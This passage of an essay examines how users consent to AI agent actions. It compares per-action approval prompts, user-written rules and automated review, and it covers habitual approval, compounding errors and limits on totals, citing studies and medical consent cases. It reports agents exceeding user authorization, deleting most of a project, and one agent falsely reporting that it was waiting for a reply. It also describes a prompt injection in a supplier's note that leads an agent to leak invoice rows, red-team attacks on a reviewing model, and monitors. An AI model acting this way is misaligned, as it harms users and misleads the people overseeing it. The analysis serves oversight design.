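People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, automated review blocked 53.9 percent, and people's own rules blocked 39.6 percent. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20 percentage points less than asking people to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automated review.

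The rules also saved little effort. Participants who wrote them answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they had no reliable advantage once Yan counted the time they spent writing the rules. They took 129 seconds on average, compared with 142 for people who approved everything and 120 under automated review.

The figure for automated review in Yan's experiment comes from a reviewing model that sent all 7 overreach actions to the participants, so any that went ahead had a person's approval. Anthropic's reviewing model let some overreach through without sending it to a person. A reviewer like that would have blocked less than the one in Yan's experiment, unless the participants would have approved every action it missed.

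### Why the rules gave so little protection

The 35 people who wrote rules made 140 choices across four categories. They chose "ask" 114 times, "never" 16 times and "allow" 10 times, and 16 people chose "ask" for all four categories. They were therefore asked about most overreach actions. They approved 133 of the 199 they were asked about, while only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This table gives the percentage of people who approved each overreach action when asked:

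| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 | 84 | 100 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 | 41 | 65 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21 | 30 | 48 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32 | 39 | 61 |
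| Read private messages | 35 | 43 | 74 |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", who would probably have refused more often, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Of all overreach actions, whether or not anyone was asked, 60 percent went ahead under people's own rules, compared with 40 percent when they were asked about every action and 46 percent under automated review.

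Yan could not establish why people approved more after writing rules. One guess is that they felt the rules were already protecting them and that any action they were asked about had passed some sort of check. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

Yan explains the weak protection by distinguishing a preference from a commitment. A person can prefer that an assistant stay out of her private messages without being ready to forbid access in all circumstances. Choosing "ask" instead of "never" lets her wait until she knows the details, but the outcome then depends entirely on what she does at the prompt.

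Before the task, participants judged two examples in each category. In 22 cases, a participant gave the same firm answer to both, either letting the assistant act automatically or forbidding the action, but then wrote the matching rule in only 11 of them. In 56 other cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example but later faced the same sort of overreach under an "ask" rule. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

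Choosing "ask" was reasonable. The task required some spending, sending and deleting, so a firm rule to allow or block all actions of one kind could go wrong. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 required ones. No required action touched private information, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the task needed. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private information, but the others could not have known in advance that the task would not require it.

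It is also debatable whether an approved action should count as a failure of consent. Yan defines overreach by the original task, but someone who is offered $12 insurance and says yes has specifically consented to buying it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which many people would call helpful. The approvals that contradict an earlier "never" are more worrying. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but probably not all of them did.

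### How much weight the experiment can bear

Nobody in the experiment stood to lose money, files or privacy. People might refuse more often if the assistant were about to open their real messages, or less often after a month of prompts. The four categories were also very coarse. A rule about spending applied equally to the airport ride and the lounge pass, so the results may reflect these particular rules more than standing rules in general.

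Yan also recruited unevenly, first assigning people to the three systems at random and then adding people only to the group that wrote rules. Results were similar in the initial random sample, where the gap between writing rules and approving every action was 25 points and the gap between writing rules and automated review was 19, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable. The experiment therefore did not show that automated review is safer than people's own rules.

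The study has a single author, and other researchers should repeat it, preferably with a different list of overreach actions. Its most reliable finding is that people mostly chose "ask", since this is a simple count and held in all four categories. The Danish results for commercial research were similar, with 62 percent wanting researchers to ask every time and few refusing outright.

### Rules that settle something

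People might find it easier to commit to a rule when they are deciding about a real case. Yan's participants wrote their rules before the assistant had done anything, while ConLeash offered a lasting permission when the agent was about to take a specific action. This may help explain why so many people in the ConLeash study chose a lasting permission, although they also had narrower options and more experience with agents.

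Yan suggests building on this. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could propose a rule that allows messages to him but still requires approval for anyone new. For actions that are easy to undo, it could count down for a few seconds and go ahead unless she cancels. The countdown is a form of nondissent, so it only makes sense while she is watching and wouldn't help the conference organizer, who is asleep while her agent works.

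Software could also show people what "ask" will mean before they choose it. The Danish app estimated how many requests a person's choices would bring and how much those choices would limit research. Yan recommends something similar for agents, with examples of the actions people would be asked to approve.

Before going to bed, the organizer could forbid permanent deletion, allow archiving, and allow messages only to addresses on the speaker list. These rules wouldn't block anything she needs done overnight, and the agent could do most of the job without another decision from her. She could leave purchases on "ask", since she can't predict which ones might come up. Those prompts would protect her only to the extent that she reads them carefully.

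## Whether asking about every action protects the person asked

Defenders of specific consent want an agent to ask before each action because approval of one named act leaves little to interpret. This advantage depends on the user actually deciding. If the conference organizer approves the 163rd prompt as automatically as the previous 162, the software has a record of her permission to delete a folder, but she may never have thought about the folder. She would then have more say if she instead made one careful decision about a whole class of actions.

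Defenders of asking about every action can reply that the user doesn't have to study every prompt. She only has to notice the one action in 200 that matters, which she couldn't do without a prompt. Whether asking protects her therefore depends largely on how often people who are prompted stop the actions they would want to stop.

### How consent becomes a habit

In *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* (2012), Ploug and Holm, who later proposed meta consent, examined a national Danish record of patients' medicines that doctors, nurses, pharmacists and care workers can consult. They ranked 18 ways of handling consent by how much control each gives the patient. In the highest-ranked version, the patient agrees to every new entry and every use of it, and a health worker explains the system to her in person. In the lowest-ranked version, entries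 and their use are compulsory, and she hears about the record only from a public campaign. Some members of the Danish Council of Ethics wanted staff to ask again every time they looked up a patient's medicines.

Ploug and Holm suspected that frequent requests for consent might defeat their own purpose. They compared them with the terms shown when installing software. People commonly agree to these without thinking, they said, because the terms are too long, the requests come often, people badly want the software, and they expect the terms to be reasonable. An agent's user is in much the same position. She may not understand the commands, the approval requests keep coming, she wants the job finished, and she assumes the agent is trying to help. Ploug and Holm admitted that their argument still needed evidence.

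Ploug and Holm (2013), in *Informed consent and routinisation*, call consent routinized when a person gives or refuses it as an unreflective habit. They contrast routinization, which makes people more likely to agree, with the "consent fatigue" that writers on biobanks describe, in which people who get too many requests stop agreeing. The habit may concern a single repeated decision, such as routine blood tests for a patient with a chronic illness, or it may spread to different decisions, such as the various blood tests of antenatal care. Ploug and Holm looked for evidence of routinization in a survey.

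Agreeing out of habit seems mostly harmless when the decision is the same each time. A man having his fortieth kidney test probably thought about it the first few times and would gain little from thinking about it again. A pregnant woman who agrees to blood tests out of habit has more to lose, because one sample may be for an iron count and the next for a genetic test that could leave her with a painful choice. An AI agent's user faces the same danger, since she clicks the same button to let the agent read a file or erase it.

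Ploug and Holm surveyed 1,372 internet users, recruited mainly through Facebook. Sixty percent did not read the terms of use for at least two of six common kinds of online service, such as banking and shopping, and 10 percent did not read them for any of the six. Depending on the service, 40 to 72 percent said this was because they had to read such terms too often or because the terms were all the same.

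Not reading isn't always thoughtless, though. For social networks, 24 percent gave only reasons such as good past experience, a recommendation or low risk, which suggests that they had decided to trust the service in general. A user who has watched an agent work well for a month may approve its prompts for similar reasons. Her approval then depends on her opinion of the agent and hardly at all on the action, so in practice she is giving general consent, even though she approves each action separately.

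*Routinisation of informed consent in online health care systems* (2015) reports a similar pattern on Denmark's official health portal, where 79 percent of respondents had read half or less of the information before using the site. Both surveys concerned website terms, whereas *The consent process* describes chemotherapy patients. Almost all of them seemed content with the information they received, but they generally saw signing the form as bureaucracy for the hospital's benefit, and one called it "standard procedure". Patients often became annoyed with the nurses when a change of drugs meant waiting for a doctor to collect a new signature. People can evidently sign by habit even for a treatment as serious as chemotherapy. These patients had at least heard an explanation before signing, unlike a user who clicks without reading.

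### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company believes many of these users approve by reflex, although it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe.

When most requests are harmless, a high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully a user reviews them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 30 of them. A perfectly careful user refuses exactly those 30 and approves the other 97 percent. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 percent, but she gets almost no protection because, on average, only about one of the 30 she refuses is a request she should refuse.

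The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful between March and August, or the agent may have improved and made fewer requests worth refusing.

People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they found them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent had allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, because they let the agent run any program it writes in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether.

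Many of these people may read the few prompts they still get, but they have chosen to let the most powerful commands run without one. Requiring approval at every step can therefore leave users with less control than requiring it at a few important steps.

### A planted command

Researchers can test whether people refuse the right requests only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do programming work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

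Testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time. Automated review blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Automated review blocked the command | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have added very little as a backup to automated review. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than automated review stopped alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that automated review blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

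The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits Ploug and Holm's account of habit, although Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command that late, or whether it assigned the timing at random. Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about 83 percent approved it even when it came early. They may have brought the habit with them from other work, or they may not have understood the command. Fewer prompts would help with habit, but they wouldn't help a user who can't understand the command.

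The testers may also have had little reason to refuse. They worked in an environment built for the study, and a programmer who believes that nothing valuable is at risk can reasonably approve a command she would refuse at work. Knowing that someone was watching probably made them more alert. Still, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often people protect their own projects.

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result, since its agent is more useful when it can run longer with fewer interruptions. It made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans that August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Its announcement of the test results did not include the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly dangerous they were. The reviewing model probably did not score well just by blocking nearly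 everything, since in March it blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees.

The test also used a kind of danger that automated review is well suited to catch. A command that erases a disk is dangerous no matter who asked for it, but whether an action is overreach depends on what the user wanted. In Yan's experiment, people read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and those who were asked about each action blocked slightly more overreach than those with automated review. Asking seems to work much better when the requests are few and easy to understand.

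Even if the people in Anthropic's test had refused three times as many commands on their own projects, they would have stopped only about 41 percent, less than half the figure for automated review. So individual approval probably protects most people less well than automated review against clearly dangerous commands in a long technical session.

### Harm outside the laboratory

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety software had flagged all of these sessions, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Sessions with manual approval had a 6.3 percent rate of serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live company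 database, compared with 2.4 percent for sessions with automated review.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which arrangement caused more harm overall. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions of each kind and the software flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with automated review. About six sessions with manual approval and seven with automated review would then be seriously harmful, and automated review would no longer have an advantage. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it examined or how often its software flagged each kind.

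Users had also chosen automated review at that time, and they may have used it for different work. Some harmful actions under manual approval may have run without any prompt, because broad standing rules stay active in that mode, while automated review sets them aside. So the comparison gives some idea of how well prompts work in practice, but it is weak evidence of how well they protect a user who reads every one.

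Anthropic concludes that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure, but the tester experiment and the flagged sessions are the only results in its announcement that compare automated review with people's decisions. In a separate trial, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get artificial attacks past the reviewing model. The model missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic had strengthened it, but Anthropic gives no figure for human reviewers facing the same attacks. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

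*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. In 158 of them, someone was harmed, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Agents wiped drives, overwrote programs and leaked passwords. The loss was permanent in 40 percent of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user was able to undo the damage.

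They traced 105 of the reports partly to the user's review of actions. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. One person using Cursor, a programming tool, switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. These 80 reports show what can happen when people tire of prompts and switch them off, but they are not evidence that people misread prompts, because nobody saw one.

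In 31 reports, including a few of the same ones, the prompt did not show what the command would do. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code is inside, which she can't learn from even a careful reading of the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action's effect can also depend on the steps around it, so seeing the action alone is sometimes not enough. Asking the user more often would not solve this problem, just as a nurse would not help a patient by repeating a request for permission in a language the patient doesn't speak.

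The counts cannot show how often prompts work, or establish that they usually fail, because a user who stops a bad command has nothing to complain about in public.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking the user less often and showing her more of what the agent did. Their system holds an agent's changes provisionally, lists the files the agent altered, and lets the user accept or reject the result at the end. It interrupts her earlier only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, which can't be undone. In their tests, agents that could inspect the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the system still held the changes for the user's decision, but she would notice the damage only if she read the final list more carefully than people seem to read prompts.

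### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

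These people volunteered, often through professional contacts or online groups, and described their own behavior. Almost half said they read carefully, while only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The groups differed, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding it, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are.

The survey gives some support to the idea that a user needs to notice only the requests that matter. About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely when a request would change or delete something or give the agent extra privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide attention when the danger is visible, but it would not help with a dangerous program that has an ordinary name like "setup.py".

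Circumstances also affect how people respond to permission requests. One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with a job due in three hours, they would not read anything. In the survey, 82.2 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which makes it more plausible that Anthropic's testers approved commands partly because they felt safe.

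Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Software that proposes a standing rule after a user has approved the same sort of action several times could turn a week of tired clicking into a lasting permission. The software should at least present the rule as a new decision, with examples of what it would allow, when the user isn't trying to finish something else.

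A refusal can be unclear as well. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing to let an agent open a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password. A patient who pulls her arm away may object to the use of that arm or to the whole test, and a good nurse would ask which. An agent should also ask what a refusal covers before it tries another way to reach the same result.

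Habitual approval also affects who can fairly rely on the answer. In Mary O'Brien's case, the ship's surgeon could rely on her raised arm because he had no way of knowing what she privately felt. A company that publishes a 97 percent approval rate, and says that many users are probably clicking by reflex, knows much more than he did. It could still reasonably treat a click as permission to search some files, but a click on the 163rd prompt would be weak evidence that the user had chosen to delete her folder.

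### Approving a plan instead of each step

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but 3 percent of its permission requests. People may decide better about a whole course of action than about each step in it. A woman with early breast cancer, for example, may spend a week choosing between operations, then hold out her arm for every later blood test without a thought. Few people would say that she had neglected to decide, because the choice of operation depends on what she values and the blood tests mostly follow from it. A plan can likewise describe what the agent intends to achieve and how, in words the user understands, while a permission prompt often shows a single command.

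But plans would attract more rejections even if people judged them no more carefully. A plan combines many steps, and one bad step can be enough for users to reject it. If users objected to each step 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would object to something in 39 percent of plans with 16 steps. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started, and users may reject one because they want a better version, even if they would permit everything in it.

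Still, users turn down two plans in five, so many of them must be paying some attention. Anthropic reports no test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan, and it is unclear whether users reject the right plans.

An approved plan, like any permission given in advance, protects the user only if the agent must ask again before departing from the plan. Users may welcome some questions while the agent works. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, since an early mistake can spoil the rest of the work.

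### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions by studying people on their own projects for several weeks, preferably without a developer in charge. They would randomly assign participants to approve every action, to approve a plan and any departures from it, or to rely on automated review. At random moments they would insert a step that the participant ought to stop, disabled so that it does nothing if she lets it through. Some of these steps should be plainly destructive. Others should only go beyond the task, because automated review has more trouble with those.

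Participants would have to agree to such tests in advance. This might make them unusually alert at first, which is one reason to continue for several weeks.

The most useful comparison would show some people a bad step as one line of a plan and others the same step as a permission prompt. If more people stopped it in the plan, that would be good evidence that people review plans more carefully than prompts, and that the 39 percent is not just a result of plans having more steps to object to. With one inserted step per person, about 120 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between stopping rates of 15 and 30 percent.

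Researchers should also count how many harmless steps each group stopped, since someone who refuses everything is safe but gets no work done. Afterwards they should show participants their decisions and ask which ones they stand by. A programmer who approves the deletion of a folder may have a backup and want the space, in which case she gave real consent to something the researchers would have counted as a mistake.

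## Whether thousands of small actions stay small when combined

A user could judge every permission prompt correctly and still get a result she would have refused, because each prompt covers only one action. General consent has a similar weakness because it relies on the assumption that individually minor acts are also minor together. In intensive care, this assumption can be false even for blood draws, for which general consent otherwise seems most reasonable.

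### Anemia from routine blood tests

One blood draw in intensive care takes about a tablespoon of blood. *Patient harm associated with serial phlebotomy and blood waste* (Bodley, Chan and colleagues, 2021) covers 428 patients who each spent at least three days in a Toronto unit. Staff drew blood an average of 3.5 times a day and took 48.1 mL daily, of which they discarded 15 mL at the bedside. At that rate, a patient staying the average of about 12 days would have 42 draws and lose almost 580 mL, more than a blood donor usually gives in one visit.

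The losses in Toronto were not unusual. *Avoidable Blood Loss in Critical Care and Patient Blood Management* (Helmer, Hottenrott and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 studies, which reported losses of about 10 to 377 mL a day. In one large study of Western European units, the average was 41.1 mL. A healthy adult makes about half a liter of blood a week and could soon replace such losses, but critically ill patients often make much less.

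Bodley and colleagues found that each extra 5 mL of blood drawn a day was associated with 17 percent higher odds of a transfusion and 18 percent higher odds of severe anemia. They adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival, but this may not fully account for sicker patients needing more tests. Other researchers think the illness causes most of the anemia. *Interventions to prevent iatrogenic anemia* cites a mathematical model in which losses of 53 mL a day would take 40 to 70 days to have such an effect on an adult of normal weight, far longer than most stays.

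Length of stay may explain part of this disagreement. According to *Anaemia secondary to critical illness*, when staff draw blood sparingly, the fall in hemoglobin over the first three days does not depend on blood tests. But after three weeks, patients who lose more blood to testing receive more transfusions.

*Small-Volume Blood Collection Tubes to Reduce Transfusions in Intensive Care* (2023) reports the STRATUS trial, which gives better evidence because it changed how much blood staff took. Twenty-five Canadian units started with standard tubes and switched, at randomly assigned times, to tubes that fill with less blood. In the main analysis, of 21,201 patients, transfusions per patient were 9 percent lower with the small tubes, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval, 21 percent lower to 5 percent higher).

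The main analysis left out patients admitted early in the pandemic, when the trial had paused. A second analysis, also planned in advance, included them and found 12 percent fewer transfusions, or about 10 fewer units of blood per 100 patients, a difference that was just statistically significant. *Big blood savings*, an announcement from the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, says the tubes reduced anemia and the need for transfusions, a stronger claim than the main result supports. Still, smaller tubes probably prevent some transfusions.

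The small tubes also seem to have almost no downside for patients or hospitals. Laboratories had too little blood for testing in at most 0.03 percent of samples, both before and after the switch. The tubes cost the same as standard ones, according to Transfusion Ontario, and testing requires only about a tenth of the blood staff normally collect.

A patient who would accept each of the 42 draws might well object to losing more than half a liter of blood, especially if most of it is thrown away. Asking her 42 times would not reveal this objection, because each question would concern only one tablespoon. The total is therefore a problem for specific consent as well as general consent. The units that changed their tubes reduced the total blood loss without asking patients, which supports the view that professional practice provides much of the protection people credit to consent.

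### The arithmetic of a long run

The equivalent for an agent is a small chance of error repeated over thousands of actions. Let p be the chance that an action is unwanted, meaning that the user would have refused it. The chance that one action is fine is 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n actions are fine is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one unwanted action is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

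| Chance that one action is unwanted | 20 actions | 200 actions | 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

An agent that gets one action in 1,000 wrong is very reliable over 20 actions, but over 2,000 the user should expect about two unwanted actions. To keep the chance of any unwanted action in those 2,000 below 5 percent, the agent's error rate could be no higher than about one in 39,000.

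Nobody knows the value of p for ordinary work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested agents from several developers and found that they went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2 percent of tasks. If errors were independent and no task ran longer than the 35-step limit the study describes, the agents overstepped in at least 0.6 percent of actions, six times the rate in the middle row of the table. But the tasks were designed to test whether agents respect their authorization, so they probably offered more chances to overstep than ordinary work does.

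The 86 percent also doesn't measure the chance of real harm. Two unwanted actions might be two newsletters filed under the wrong label, and a user could sensibly give broad permission knowing this will happen. A defender of general consent only has to show that the user would tolerate the likely mistakes. Whether she would depends on how the mistakes cluster and whether she can reverse them.

### When one mistake leads to another

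Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of 100 and gets a tenth of its actions wrong in that run, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. On average, one action in 1,000 is wrong. If mistakes were independent at that rate, a run of 2,000 actions would have an 86 percent chance of containing at least one. Here the chance is 1 percent, but the bad run contains about 200 mistakes.

A user would find this agent harder to judge because its errors are clustered. She would have a 61 percent chance of seeing 50 perfect runs in a row, and might then reasonably give the agent more freedom just before a bad run. If the errors were independent, she would see a mistake or two in most runs and learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

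Agents' errors seem to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 recorded runs in programming, computer use and science. In the programming and computer-use runs, where they had every step labeled as correct or incorrect, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. Some of this may be because agents do badly throughout hard tasks, and a wrong step is not always one the user would have refused. But it is clearly a poor assumption that errors are independent of each other.

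An agent builds each step on the results of earlier ones, so a false belief can shape everything that follows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

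Earlier mistakes can also lead to later ones because they stay in the record the model reads as it works. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. It estimates that between a fifth and a half of the failures on three sets of test tasks resembled self-conditioning, although judging which failures count is subjective.

Stopping an agent early is more useful when errors cluster. If the first error leads to many others, stopping there prevents most of the damage, but it would prevent only a few chance errors if errors were independent. Early stopping also requires somebody to notice the first error. Rahman and colleagues found that in 38.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never detected the first one. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72 percent contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most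 of those no agent acted on it. A language model labeled those runs, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

### What the user can undo

Of the 2,000 actions in the conference organizer's overnight run, about 50, mostly emails, could not be reversed. If one action in 1,000 is unwanted and she reverses every mistake she can, the chance that at least one remains falls from 86 percent to about 5 percent. This is a strong argument for giving broad permission only for reversible actions. However, if she notices only half of the reversible mistakes, the chance is 64 percent.

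It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person undoing the action can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring the old text of a public document from a backup therefore doesn't fully undo an edit that outsiders have already read.

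Undoing an action can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased whatever someone else had written since the agent's edit. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit and kept the later work if the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes unresolved. A user who checks an agent's work a month later may therefore be able to safely undo far less than one who checks the next morning.

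Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a list of 536 agent tools, rated by how easily someone could reverse their effects. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75. Where he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to undo than its rating indicated. This was a small, informal check by one of the list's compilers, but it suggests that "reversible" is a less reliable category than it sounds.

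### Steps that are harmful only together

Repeated blood draws do harm because each one removes a little more blood. Other acts are harmful only in combination. Two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so a pharmacist has to check everything a patient takes. The formula can't account for this kind of harm, because p could be zero for every step considered alone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain and colleagues, describes a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in one supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, but sending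 it would disclose the invoice rows she had said to keep back.

As this example shows, combining small actions is at least as much a problem for asking about each step as for giving one broad permission with a clear limit. The user's broad instruction was clear and did not cover sending the rows. A prompt about the single action could mislead her, because she might click yes without knowing what the file contains. Her click would look like specific consent, but she would not have meaningfully agreed to disclose the rows.

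*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. An assistant is allowed to reveal only when its user is free, but it chooses which times to offer based on why she is busy. Its choices can therefore leak the reason, and someone could detect the leak only by comparing several runs.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps people catch such problems. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. Some of the malicious requests were plainly forbidden, such as sending a file to a banned recipient, while others were wrong only because of earlier steps.

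| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

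Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect (for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor) may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each prompt had only 20 users, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

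Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with the statement and the same number with the log. They might also do worse in ordinary work, where malicious requests are rare and people have less reason to be suspicious. At 33 seconds each, 2,000 approvals would take more than 18 hours, so a prompt like this is practical only at a few important points.

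A program can do some of this checking. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files and blocks actions that would violate the user's instructions. For one of the two agents they tested, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did, which many real systems may not keep.

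### Limits on the total

Defenders of general consent can answer much of this by changing what the permission covers. A patient could agree to routine blood tests up to a certain volume, and a user could let an agent send up to 50 messages. Going over either limit would need new consent, and someone would check the results at the end.

Medicine already has some limits of this kind. Helmer and colleagues report that PETAL, an American research network, recommended taking no more than 120 mL of blood a day for research, depending on the study. A daily limit of 120 mL would still allow 600 mL in five days, so a permission that lasts for a whole hospital stay also needs a limit for the whole stay.

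Separate limits can also fail when several agents act at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. When a warning of rising prices reached all the agents, they bought at the same time. Every order was within the limit, but the company's unrecoverable losses averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents and the same overall limit, the losses reached 48 times that amount.

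As a remedy, they tested a shared budget that sets aside the likely loss before each purchase and refuses the purchase if too little is left. It kept all 300 simulated runs within the limit. It approved every ordinary purchase before the warning but only 14 percent of those in the rush that followed. Stopping the agents once losses had reached the limit worked less well, because some purchases had already gone through. Under that approach, losses reached 2.2 times the limit when they were reported late.

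The budget measures likely loss instead of counting purchases, because a count would treat a canceled draft order and a signed long-term contract the same. It therefore depends on accurate risk estimates. When the risk estimates were half the true values, 32 percent of simulated runs went over the limit. The simulation's designers also chose its prices and odds, and a user would find it much harder to estimate the likely loss from an embarrassing email than from a purchase order.

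### Asking again, and checking afterwards

Asking for consent again at a threshold can work better than another ordinary prompt if the request includes the total so far. A doctor could say that tests have taken 250 mL of blood since Monday and ask whether to continue them daily. But the patients who lose the most blood are often the least able to answer. In the Toronto unit, 51 percent of patients were on a ventilator when they arrived, so the decision would often fall to a relative or to the doctors.

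An agent's user can usually answer when asked, and even a guessed threshold can be informative. If she expected 47 messages and the agent is about to send a 60th, something has probably gone wrong. She should set only a few thresholds, though, because with dozens she would soon be approving out of habit again.

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the company could approve up to 50 more purchases in each period after the budget ran out. These approvals let 93 percent of later purchases go ahead and added $75,000 of risk, which somebody had knowingly accepted. This seems a fair use of general consent, since one permission covers ordinary business and someone makes a new decision when the total becomes unusual.

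Limits on totals do little about combinations of actions. The agent in the invoice case was going to send one small file to one approved person, which would have stayed within almost any limit on messages, recipients or size. The user needs a rule about where information may go, such as "no invoice rows outside the company", and a way to find out whether the file contains them.

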